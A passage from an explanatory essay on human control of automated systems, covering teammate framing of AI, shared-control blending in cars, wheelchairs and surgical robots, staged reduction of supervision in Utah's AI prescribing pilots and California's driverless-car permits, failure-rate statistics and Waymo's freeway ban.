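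Much of the trouble was practical. Of the 165 people in the structured group whose behaviour the researchers classified, 77 could not meet their partner online, and only 37 used Copilot together as instructed. This is the coordination effort that Klein and colleagues warned about, and it can be greater than the effort saved by a team process that seems sensible.

### Changing the name

The simplest way to present a machine as a teammate is to describe it as one. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources and found that 23% worked for organisations that listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts.

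The researchers then gave managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. The documents were identical for everyone, but some managers read that they themselves had drafted them with an AI tool, others that the drafts came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and others that a human employee called Alex had written them. Across the 813 managers in the analysis, the description made no significant difference to any main outcome.

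Results differed between the tool and AI-employee descriptions among managers whose employers already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, as the table shows. The review score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors managers found with the share of their corrections that were right.

| Measure | AI tool | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review score | 0.44 | −0.07 |
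| Requested another review, at a possible cost | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points |

Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* gives a real example that supports Shneiderman's concern about responsibility. At a company with an AI agent called Kevin, people respond to an error by asking why Kevin made a mistake. This distracts them from asking who gave Kevin the job and who should have checked the work.

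The evidence is still thin. If 23% of the managers in the experiment came from such organisations, only about 60 managers from those organisations read each description. The descriptions also differed in more than the name. Managers had "recently started using" the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. Six months without trouble might be a good reason to check less carefully. Some of the extra requests for review may have been sensible, because the experiment rewarded managers for requesting one when they had missed more than half the errors.

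Summaries have tended to omit these limits. In its account of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), BCG says managers found 18% fewer errors but doesn't mention that the effect was confined to a subgroup. This evidence gives a company that has never put AI on its organisation charts little reason to expect that calling an agent an employee will make its managers careless.

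The word "teammate" can also affect what people think of a machine before they use it. In one of three studies in *What's in a Name?* (2026), 505 students read about a new AI system joining their team, described as either a tool or a teammate. Students who read "teammate" attributed more of a mind to the system, including goals and feelings. Students who attributed more of a mind to it also rated it more useful and were more willing to interact with it. But once the researchers accounted for that effect, the word itself lowered both ratings by more than the attribution of a mind had raised them. None of the students worked with the system, so their ratings might have changed once they found out how good it was.

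People may also judge their own work differently. Guillory, Nastasi and colleagues (2026) found that people who worked with technology in the role of a tool thought they were more accurate than people who worked with it in the role of a teammate. That confidence is useful only if they are more accurate, since overconfident people may check less.

In the second part of the Gap experiment, some employees learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner", while others had standard instruction in its features. The partnership group wrote better documents, but the difference appeared mainly among the strongest ones. That group had also practised refining their requests over several exchanges, which could help regardless of what they called Copilot. And they worked in the afternoon, after the troublesome pair task, while the comparison group worked in the morning. Because of these differences, the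 improvement cannot be attributed to the idea of a partner.

### Human-like behaviour and competence

A friendly manner can make a machine seem more like a teammate without making it seem more useful. *Out of sync* (2026) followed student teams that worked with one of two AI agents over five weeks. Students rated the Supportive Agent as less helpful than the Cognitive Agent, but used more words associated with teammates and peers when they reflected on it. The difference in vocabulary was large, at 1.09 standard deviations, but the plausible range was wide, from almost zero to more than two.

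Teams with the supportive agent initially rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did, but rated it higher by the end. In a short experiment, the researchers would have seen only the lower ratings. They excluded one of the five sessions because of a technical error, so the timing of the change is uncertain.

Ju and Aral randomly varied their agents' personalities and found that the effect depended on the human partner's personality. Conscientious people made better images with agents prompted to be open to new ideas, while extroverted people did worse with conscientious agents. Some of these differences could be due to chance because there are so many possible pairings, so a company would need to confirm them before matching agents to its staff.

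According to Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, the psychologist Harris-Watson has found that people's responses to AI depend more on its competence than on its likability, though likability still matters. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) also suggests that competence matters. People played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on one another's hints. The AI agents they rated highly for teamwork also had some of the best scores on objective measures.

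Players may have liked those agents for winning, or for giving hints that were easy to interpret, which also helps a team win. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to keep an agent's skill at the game fixed and change only how clearly it signals its intentions. The revised scripts in the robotics competition came close to such a test. The robot was no better at checking its own grip, but the operator could see what it was about to do and stop it in time.

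## Designs that combine human control with automation

In his 2020 paper, Shneiderman also looked for compromises between the two sides of each of his contrasts: designs that automate some functions and leave a person effective control over the rest. He proposed that developers could build proven automatic functions into a device that a person directs, or give a machine autonomous features as long as these are comprehensible, predictable and controllable.

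Anti-lock brakes are a proven automatic function in a car that a person controls. The driver decides when to brake, and the system rapidly releases and reapplies the brake pressure so that the wheels keep their grip.

A thermostat automatically turns on the heating when the room is colder than the setting. A good one, as Shneiderman describes it, shows the room temperature and the current setting, so the resident can see why the heating is on. The resident can also change the setting and hear the system respond. Newer thermostats that learn a household's routine can save energy, but they are somewhat less predictable if the heating comes on at 5 a.m. for no obvious reason.

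Neither compromise specifies how the person and the machine should share a task from moment to moment. Designers can give each a different function, average their commands, let the person act within limits the machine enforces, or let the machine act while the person corrects it in words.

### Different functions for the person and the machine

A phone camera automates some functions, such as focusing, and leaves others to the user. The user can also correct the focus, but has to notice a mistake first. The live preview helps, but a slightly blurred face can look sharp on a small screen, and the user may discover the error only when it is too late to retake the photo. Magnifying the area in focus in the preview would make the focus easier to check.

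Most commercial surgical robots have no autonomy, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, which suggests camera handling as a natural first task to automate. Software can keep the instruments in the centre of the picture, and the surgeon can take back control of the camera when necessary. This relieves the surgeon of a routine chore while leaving surgical decisions to them.

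*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* automates more of the work. In a simulated gallbladder operation, a robotic assistant lifts the liver and pulls tissue aside while the surgeon separates the gallbladder from the liver. The researchers compared the robot with human assistants at three levels of experience, with the same surgeon throughout so that differences in surgical technique would not affect the comparison.

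When a robot holds tissue for a surgeon, the surgeon's cut depends on how tightly the robot is holding it. If the robot pulls harder as the scissors close, the tissue may tear even though the surgeon and the robot have each done their own job. Johnson and colleagues objected to dividing work into separate tasks for this reason. The surgeon therefore needs to see which way the robot will pull next and have a quick way to make it hold still.

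### Averaging two commands

In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same movement at the same time. The simplest method averages their commands:

command = (1 − a) × human input + a × machine input

The software's share of control, a, ranges from 0, when the person steers alone, to 1, when the software does. If a driver steers 10° to the right, the software commands 0° and a is 0.3, the car steers 0.7 × 10° + 0.3 × 0° = 7° to the right.

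Powered wheelchairs commonly blend the user's commands with those of software. This can help someone whose hand shakes. If the software's share is 0.3, a 5° tremor in the joystick turns the chair by only 3.5°. Some designers keep the share constant, as in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020), where obstacle-avoidance software adjusts an operator's commands. Others vary it, as in the surgical system described in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, which changes the blend according to the software's confidence level.

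Averaging the human's and the software's inputs can fail when there are two good answers. Suppose a tree stands in the middle of a wide track. The driver steers 20° left and the software steers 20° right, and either would miss the tree. If the two inputs are weighted equally, the vehicle goes straight and hits the tree. The table shows the results for other weightings, with left as negative.

| Machine's share (a) | Steering | Result |
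|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −16° | The car passes on the left, with almost no help from the software |
| 0.3 | −8° | The car turns left, perhaps too little to miss the tree |
| 0.5 | 0° | The car hits the tree |
| 0.9 | +16° | The car passes on the right, against the driver's choice |

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, proves a general version of this result. If the person or the machine has more than one plausible route, averaging their preferred routes does not, in general, give the best combination of safety, efficiency and agreement with the person.

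Averaging is the right method when each has a single route and the machine's uncertainty follows a bell curve. In that case, the machine's best share is:

a = γ ÷ (γ + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the machine's command, a measure of its uncertainty, and γ sets how far the machine may depart from the person's command. With γ = 3 and σ² = 7, the machine's share is 0.3. If better sensors reduce σ² to 3, the machine's share rises to 0.5. Keeping a car centred in its lane is close to this case, because a lane has only one centre.

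In Trautman's alternative, the software keeps several safe routes available and compares them in light of what the person is doing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software in the tree example scores the right-hand route 0.6 and the left-hand route 0.4. The driver is steering left, so the left-hand route gets 0.9 for agreement and the right-hand route 0.1. Multiplying the scores gives 0.36 for left and 0.06 for right, so the car goes left, along a route that the software has already checked. In this way, a person's command can change the machine's choice without the two cancelling out.

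The method still depends on an accurate model of what the person intends, and Trautman ran no experiments for the 2015 paper. In *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016), Trautman concludes that averaging cannot be used for assisted driving at all. That seems too strong for lane keeping, where the driver and the automation usually agree on the route.

Some commands cannot be averaged. For example, a robot that moves on a grid cannot combine "up" and "right" into a single step. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) solves this by blending probabilities, so the robot sometimes goes up and sometimes right. The resulting command is always valid, but the operator cannot predict which one it will be.

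When a system averages a person's command with the software's, neither has final control. People may also adapt to the averaging in ways that later cause errors. For example, a driver who gets only 7° after asking for 10° may learn to ask for about 14°. If the software then switches off, the car turns more sharply than the driver intended, by over 40%. Drivers therefore need to see or feel how much the software is contributing, perhaps through a force on the steering wheel, and to get a clear warning when its share changes.

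### Limits that the machine enforces

A designer can also have a system follow a person's commands unless they would break a fixed limit. Because the limit is fixed, people can learn it. Tesla's speed cap on remote driving is one example. Shneiderman's examples include breath-test locks that keep drunk drivers from starting their cars, controls that slow trains on curves, and oven doors that stay locked above 600°F.

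The point at which automatic brakes must take over from the driver depends on road conditions. On a dry road, a car travelling at 30 mph might need 11 metres to stop once its brakes are on. If the automatic brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the software can leave the driver in full control until an obstacle is about 14 metres away. A driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds would have to notice the obstacle at 31 metres. If rain halved the car's grip, the automatic brakes would have to act at about 25 metres, so the software needs a good estimate of the road's grip.

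Toyota applied the idea more broadly in Guardian, a driver-assistance system it presented in 2019. According to Toyota, the driver controls the car except when Guardian anticipates an incident and makes a correction in coordination with the driver's input. The company modelled this on fighter jets, in which the pilot moves the stick and a flight-control system translates the pilot's intention into movements of the aircraft.

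Gill Pratt, who led Toyota's research institute, described a "dynamically changing safety envelope" in Auto Express' *New Toyota Guardian driver assistance revealed at CES 2019* (2019). As the driver nears the edge of this envelope, the system nudges the car back towards safety. In the averaging formula, the machine's share is close to zero in the middle of the envelope and rises near the edge.

Toyota acknowledged that such an envelope is much harder to build for a car than for a jet, because a car has to keep detecting pedestrians and other vehicles (Digital Trends, 2019). A flight-control system can calculate many of a jet's limits from its speed and angle, but a car's onboard sensors cannot detect another car hidden behind a van. One test course simulated a car suddenly emerging from a driveway between parked vehicles.

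Giving software the final decision on whether a command is safe is a problem when the person has better information. Trautman compares two situations. In one, a driver looks up from a book, wrongly believes the car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel towards oncoming traffic. The software ignores the unsafe command and keeps the car on course. In the other, the car is waiting to join heavy traffic, and the driver makes eye contact with someone who is leaving a gap. The software finds no route safe enough, so it rejects the driver's command and the car stays where it is.

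An override would let a driver free the waiting car, but a startled driver could also trigger it. It should therefore require a deliberate action that a driver is unlikely to perform in a panic, such as holding down a separate button. Pressing the accelerator, which business groups treated as an override in the Benavides case, is a poor choice because a distracted driver can do it by accident.

People also need to know where a limit is before they reach it. A driver who feels the wheel stiffen near the edge of a lane can correct the car's course, or prepare to override the software if it has mistaken a shadow for a kerb. The car should also warn the driver when a dirty sensor has disabled automatic braking, because the driver may otherwise rely on it.

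Limits can constrain a machine's commands as well as a person's. A run-time safety monitor is a separate program that checks a machine as it works and stops it if it breaks a rule. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) tested a learned surgical program on four live rabbits. The program completed the appendectomy in three, controlling the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, one robotic arm was in an awkward joint position when the program was due to take over, and a monitor stopped the program before any of its commands affected tissue.

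Another monitor would have stopped the robot if an instrument had strayed more than 5 millimetres from the fixed point around which it should pivot. The largest error was 0.84 millimetres. Monitors like these can be simple and reliable because they check only angles and distances. For the same reason, they would not detect a program that was cutting the wrong tissue while the robot's joints stayed within their limits. Stopping the robot is also less safe halfway through an incision than before it begins.

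### Correcting a surgical robot in words

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets a surgeon correct a robot, much as a surgeon can tell a trainee "a little to the left" without taking over the instruments. The software controls a research version of the da Vinci robot during one part of a gallbladder removal. The robot grasps the gallbladder, puts three clips on each of two tubes and cuts both tubes. This takes 17 steps, including the movements back to reload or change instruments.

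The software consists of two neural networks, a planner and a controller. Every three seconds, the planner analyses the five latest pictures from the camera inside the body. It produces the next step in words, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also produces a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that indicates whether the correction is needed. The controller receives the correction if the flag is on, and the ordinary step otherwise. It uses this instruction and the camera images to generate about two seconds of movement. Because the instructions are in words, a surgeon can replace them by speaking.

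*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data. Two research assistants operated the robot by hand on 34 pig gallbladders and recorded more than 18,000 demonstrations, totalling about 20 hours. For some recordings, they deliberately started with the instruments in the wrong place and showed how to recover. They used clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors before the blades closed, so they could repeat the movements on the same tissue.

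Recovery matters because small risks add up over 17 steps. If each step succeeded 95% of the time and any failure ended the operation, 42% of operations would succeed. If the robot could recover from half its failures, 65% would succeed.

In the main test, the robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight new pig gallbladders without a person correcting it, though people still loaded the clips and changed the instruments. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the planner's accuracy was 97% for the next step, 95% for whether a correction was needed, and 70% for which of 18 corrections to make. The robot probably succeeded despite the 70% accuracy because the planner could try again three seconds later. It was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, although it moved the instruments more smoothly and moved them less.

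Eight successes out of eight are consistent with a true success rate as low as 63%. The organs were also outside the body, so the robot did not have to handle breathing or real bleeding. The team excluded about 10% of gallbladders from the training data because of abnormal anatomy, such as a branching artery, although a surgeon cannot exclude a patient for that reason.

Other surgical software has had more trouble with unfamiliar conditions. In tests under such conditions, the model in *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) succeeded on 54% of individual steps, compared with 30% for a general-purpose robot model. The researchers scored individual steps because few attempts at a whole task succeeded even under familiar conditions.

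All the corrections in the eight operations came from the planner, so the result is evidence that the robot can correct itself, but it shows much less about correction by a surgeon. The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) says the robot responded to voice commands and learned from them. This shows that spoken correction is possible, but not how often it would prevent an injury.

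The surgeon should be able to overrule the robot, but spoken corrections take time. Noticing a mistake might take one second and describing it another two, by which time the robot's scissors could have closed. Speech is therefore suitable for correcting the robot's positioning, but a foot pedal that stops it at once is better for cutting.

Showing the surgeon the planner's current instruction beside the video would help distinguish planner errors from controller errors. The controller is at fault if the instruction is "clip the right tube" and the instrument is moving towards the left one, whereas an instruction to "clip the left tube" when that tube already has three clips is the planner's error. Instructions can also be ambiguous, since "left" could mean the surgeon's left or the patient's. An instruction unlike any in the training data may have no useful effect.

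### Previews, undo and activity records

Shneiderman recommends that designers show users the objects they are working on, make actions quick and reversible, and report progress and completion. These features help with any of the four arrangements.

A preview is most useful when it shows the result of an action in a form that people can judge. A wheelchair could project its intended path onto the floor, so that the user can see the path bend towards a doorway and redirect the chair. A list of motor commands would be accurate but useless. The preview also has to appear early enough for the user to react.

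Being able to undo an action gives people more time to find a mistake. Shneiderman notes that market managers with adequate trading records can often repair the damage from a "flash crash", in which automated trading causes huge losses within minutes. Nobody can undo the cutting of a bile duct, so the surgical robot needs an approval gate before each of its two cuts. The gates would add little time, because the robot already stops before cutting so that someone can replace the clip applier with scissors. The surgeon could inspect the clips during that pause.

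Shneiderman also wants every robot to have the equivalent of a flight recorder. For shared control, it should store the person's command, the machine's command and the machine's share of control separately. If a wheelchair hits a table and the log shows only that it steered straight ahead, the user will probably get the blame. With all three values, investigators could see that the user steered left, the software steered right and averaging the two commands caused the crash. Records of near misses would let engineers fix the same fault before anyone was hurt.

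### Matching the design to the task

In an article carried by the NZ Herald, the engineer Mary Cummings objected that Shneiderman's separation of human control from automation was not new. She argued that the degree of collaboration should depend on how uncertain the system is and how serious the outcome could be. Her example was a nuclear reactor, where people may react too slowly to insert the control rods in an emergency. Shneiderman also makes an exception for control rods, so in practice they disagree less than her criticism suggests.

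The table breaks Cummings's criteria into three that a designer can estimate: the time available, whether anyone can undo the action, and how well engineers understand the task. None of the designs suits an action that is fast, irreversible and poorly understood. Changing such a task is usually better, for example by slowing a wheelchair in a crowd so that its user has time to steer.

| Task | Time available | Can someone undo it? | How well understood | Suitable design |
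|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing a phone camera | Seconds | Usually, with another picture | Well | Separate functions, with a touch to correct the focus |
| Keeping a car in its lane | Continuous small adjustments | Yes, if the error is small | Well, with one sensible path | Averaged commands |
| Braking for a pedestrian | Often less than a second | No | Fairly well | The driver controls the car until automatic braking enforces a limit |
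| Steering a wheelchair through a crowd | Seconds, at low speed | Usually | Poorly | The user steers, within limits on speed and distance |
| Positioning a surgical clip | Several seconds | Yes, until the clip closes | Well, in ordinary anatomy | The robot acts and the surgeon corrects it in words |
| Cutting a clipped tube | As long as the surgeon needs | No | Well, in ordinary anatomy | The robot waits for approval |
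| Operating on unusual anatomy | Varies | Often not | Poorly | The surgeon guides the instruments and the robot filters out tremor |

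## Reducing supervision as evidence accumulates

A surgeon who must approve each cut before a robot makes it may refuse a few at first and then none of the next thousand. Approving each cut may then take more effort than it is worth, and the hospital could consider checking recordings afterwards instead.

Staged release changes the level of supervision in steps. An organisation records how a machine performs under close supervision and applies a test it chose in advance. Depending on the result, the organisation loosens supervision, keeps it as it is or returns to a stricter stage.

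The delivery company, for example, could have an employee approve each of the robot's first 500 road crossings. If the employee refuses no more than one as unsafe, the robot starts crossing alone and the employee reviews the video each evening. If the employee refuses more than one, engineers fix the software and restart the count. After any later near miss, the employee goes back to approving every crossing. The company should write these rules before it sees any results, because a manager who wants to cut costs can usually find a reason to excuse a second refusal.

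### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions to adults without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review that change what happens when the AI makes a mistake.

| Stage | Physician's check | What happens to a wrong prescription |
|---|---|---|
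| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription in advance | It goes no further if the physician notices the mistake |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews decisions afterwards | The patient may start using it before the review |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | The patient may use it without any physician seeing it |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) adds that the second-stage reviews are daily and that the pilot ends on 5 October 2027. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it does not treat severe acne. A day's delay in finding a mistake is usually tolerable because a patient who reacts badly to a cream can stop using it, but the same delay would not be tolerable with insulin, where a wrong dose can kill within hours.

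Nolla also has a financial reason to reach the later stages. It charges from $4.99 a month, and if a physician's time costs $150 an hour and a review takes three minutes, each review costs $7.50.

The stages depend on numbers of patients, which don't set a standard for how well the AI must perform. According to Nolla, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, a physician would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions. Before loosening supervision, the state would need to know whether these disagreements were differences of preference or dangerous mistakes, and to decide how many dangerous mistakes it would accept.

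An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then sample about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting each class separately is sensible, since a good record with blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence about antidepressants. But with a 10% sample, reviewers see only about one in ten of the faulty renewals that go out.

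In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). According to the department's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, the state audits its pilots and can end an agreement at any time. However, it cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs federal review.

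### California's permit stages

California applies a similar sequence to driverless vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones. Ten cars each driving 200 miles a day would finish a 50,000-mile phase in 25 days.

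The manufacturer also submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The safety case must address at least 14 areas, according to the law firm Covington. Before allowing deployment, the department must find that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury, though the rules do not define "unreasonable risk".

Like Utah's patient numbers, California's mileage sets a minimum amount of evidence, and officials judge whether the evidence is good enough. This lets them consider a worrying near miss that a fixed formula might ignore. It also means a company cannot know beforehand what would count as failing, and a department under political pressure could be lenient.

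### How much a clean record shows

Even if physicians find nothing wrong with Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the AI's failure rate could still be above zero. If it got 3% of prescriptions wrong, the chance of 100 good ones in a row would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make that record less likely, so statisticians call 3% the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

For any number of trials, *n*, the upper limit is the failure rate *p* that satisfies:

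(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. This approximation is called the rule of three.

| Record without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 patients | 3% |
| 250 renewals in one class of drug | 1.2% |
| 500 patients | 0.6% |
| 50,000 miles | One failure per 16,700 miles |
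| 500,000 miles | One failure per 167,000 miles |

A single failure raises the limit from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If one of the first 500 prescriptions were wrong, the limit would be 0.95%, and the pilot would need about 790 patients in total, with no further failure, to bring it down to 0.6%.

A regulator can also use the rule to decide how large the next stage should be. After 100 prescriptions without an error, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would mean 12 wrong prescriptions among the next 400 patients. That may be acceptable if the worst result is a rash. For a more dangerous drug, the next stage should be smaller or the physician should keep approving prescriptions for longer.

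The rule gives less reassurance about cars. In the cities where Waymo operates, the human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. A car that drove the 50,000 miles California requires without an injury crash could still have a rate 16 times as high. A car with ten times the benchmark rate would have a 15% chance of driving that far without one. The requirement can therefore reveal a very dangerous system, but 50,000 miles is too short a distance to show that a system is as safe as a human driver.

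Deaths are rarer still. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

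Waymo had driven 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, which would fall just short of the lower figure even if nobody had died in a crash. No company could collect that much evidence before its first commercial trip, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other methods as well as test driving.

One option is to count more frequent events that may precede serious crashes. California's new rules require companies to report hard braking, system failures and immobilised vehicles. These events provide evidence much sooner, but their relation to deaths is uncertain. A car that rarely brakes hard might be driving smoothly or failing to detect hazards.

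### Why a good record can mislead

Some records reflect a person's corrections as well as the AI's performance. Suppose the AI drafts five bad prescriptions for the first 100 patients and the physician stops four of them. Only one patient receives a bad prescription, but the rate would rise from 1% to 5% if the physician stopped checking in advance. The test should therefore count the drafts that the physician changed rather than the patients who came to harm. A safety driver's corrections are harder to count because, as Waymo has pointed out, some may be unconscious. California's second testing phase avoids this problem because it has no driver.

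Reviewers also miss failures. If they catch only half, finding none in 100 prescriptions supports an upper limit of 6% on the failure rate instead of 3%. The paid testers who reviewed Claude Code's commands caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones. If physicians caught the same share of failures, the limit would be about 22%. The state could measure how often physicians catch errors by adding a few deliberately wrong drafts to the first stage, where no patient would receive them.

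A software update can introduce a fault that the earlier record provides no evidence about. Waymo's 2025 school-bus recall covered software from the 20 August release up to, but not including, the 5 November release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. If Nolla changed its model after 300 patients, a clean record by the 500th would include only 200 trials of the new version, so the upper limit for that version would be 1.5%.

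Collecting all the evidence again after every small update would be impractical and would discourage companies from fixing faults. A developer can instead rerun old test cases and send the update to a few cars first. California requires a permit modification for seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation. Covington notes that such a modification brings further requirements for mileage and documents.

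Conditions can change even when the software does not. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes how an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. Miles driven on dry roads do little to predict what a car will do on a flooded one. Nolla's AI relies partly on photographs of faces, so its early record might not apply to later patients with different skin tones or worse cameras.

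The rule of three also assumes independent trials. Having 1,000 cars with the same software correctly pass the same set of cones provides much less evidence than having one car correctly pass 1,000 different sets. Failures also cluster, because a situation that makes one car fail is likely to make others with the same software fail.

A company can get a clean record by trying repeatedly, so a valid test has to include the failed attempts. A delivery robot that made a mistake in 4% of crossings would have less than a 2% chance of completing 100 crossings without one. But if the company restarted the count after each mistake without fixing anything, the robot would reach 100 in a row after about 1,460 crossings on average.

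### Waymo's freeway permission

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. The following April, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*. After similar incidents in California on 18 May, the state imposed restrictions and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide.

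Waymo began updating the software on 16 June under a recall of 3,871 vehicles, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that another tried the next day to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. A DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered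 zones where people were working.

Waymo said the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The department was still right to act, because the entries showed a risk that it could address before a car hit a worker. Waymo's low injury-crash rate was a weak defence, because its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

The order withdrew permission only where the evidence no longer supported it. Waymo's cars continued to carry passengers on city streets, and the company kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, as in California's first permit stage. Sataua reports that Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, where the order did not apply. This was sensible, because the same software fault could affect its cars in other states.

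On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a failure that can also happen on the city streets where the cars still operate.

It is unclear whether Waymo's latest update had already failed. Wilkins, relying on the recall notice, dates an entry by three cars to a few days after the 6 November update, but the department dates the Burlingame incident to the day before it. If these are the same incident, it is not evidence of whether the update worked.

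The department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has given no timetable for its decision. Total mileage would be a poor measure of this, because a car that met a closure once every 5,000 freeway miles would meet only ten in 50,000 miles. A car that enters about one closure in four could still respond correctly to all ten. To show that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 varied closures without a mistake. It could stage many of them on a test track or in simulation, then check the results on real freeways with a specialist at the wheel, counting every time the specialist has to steer away.
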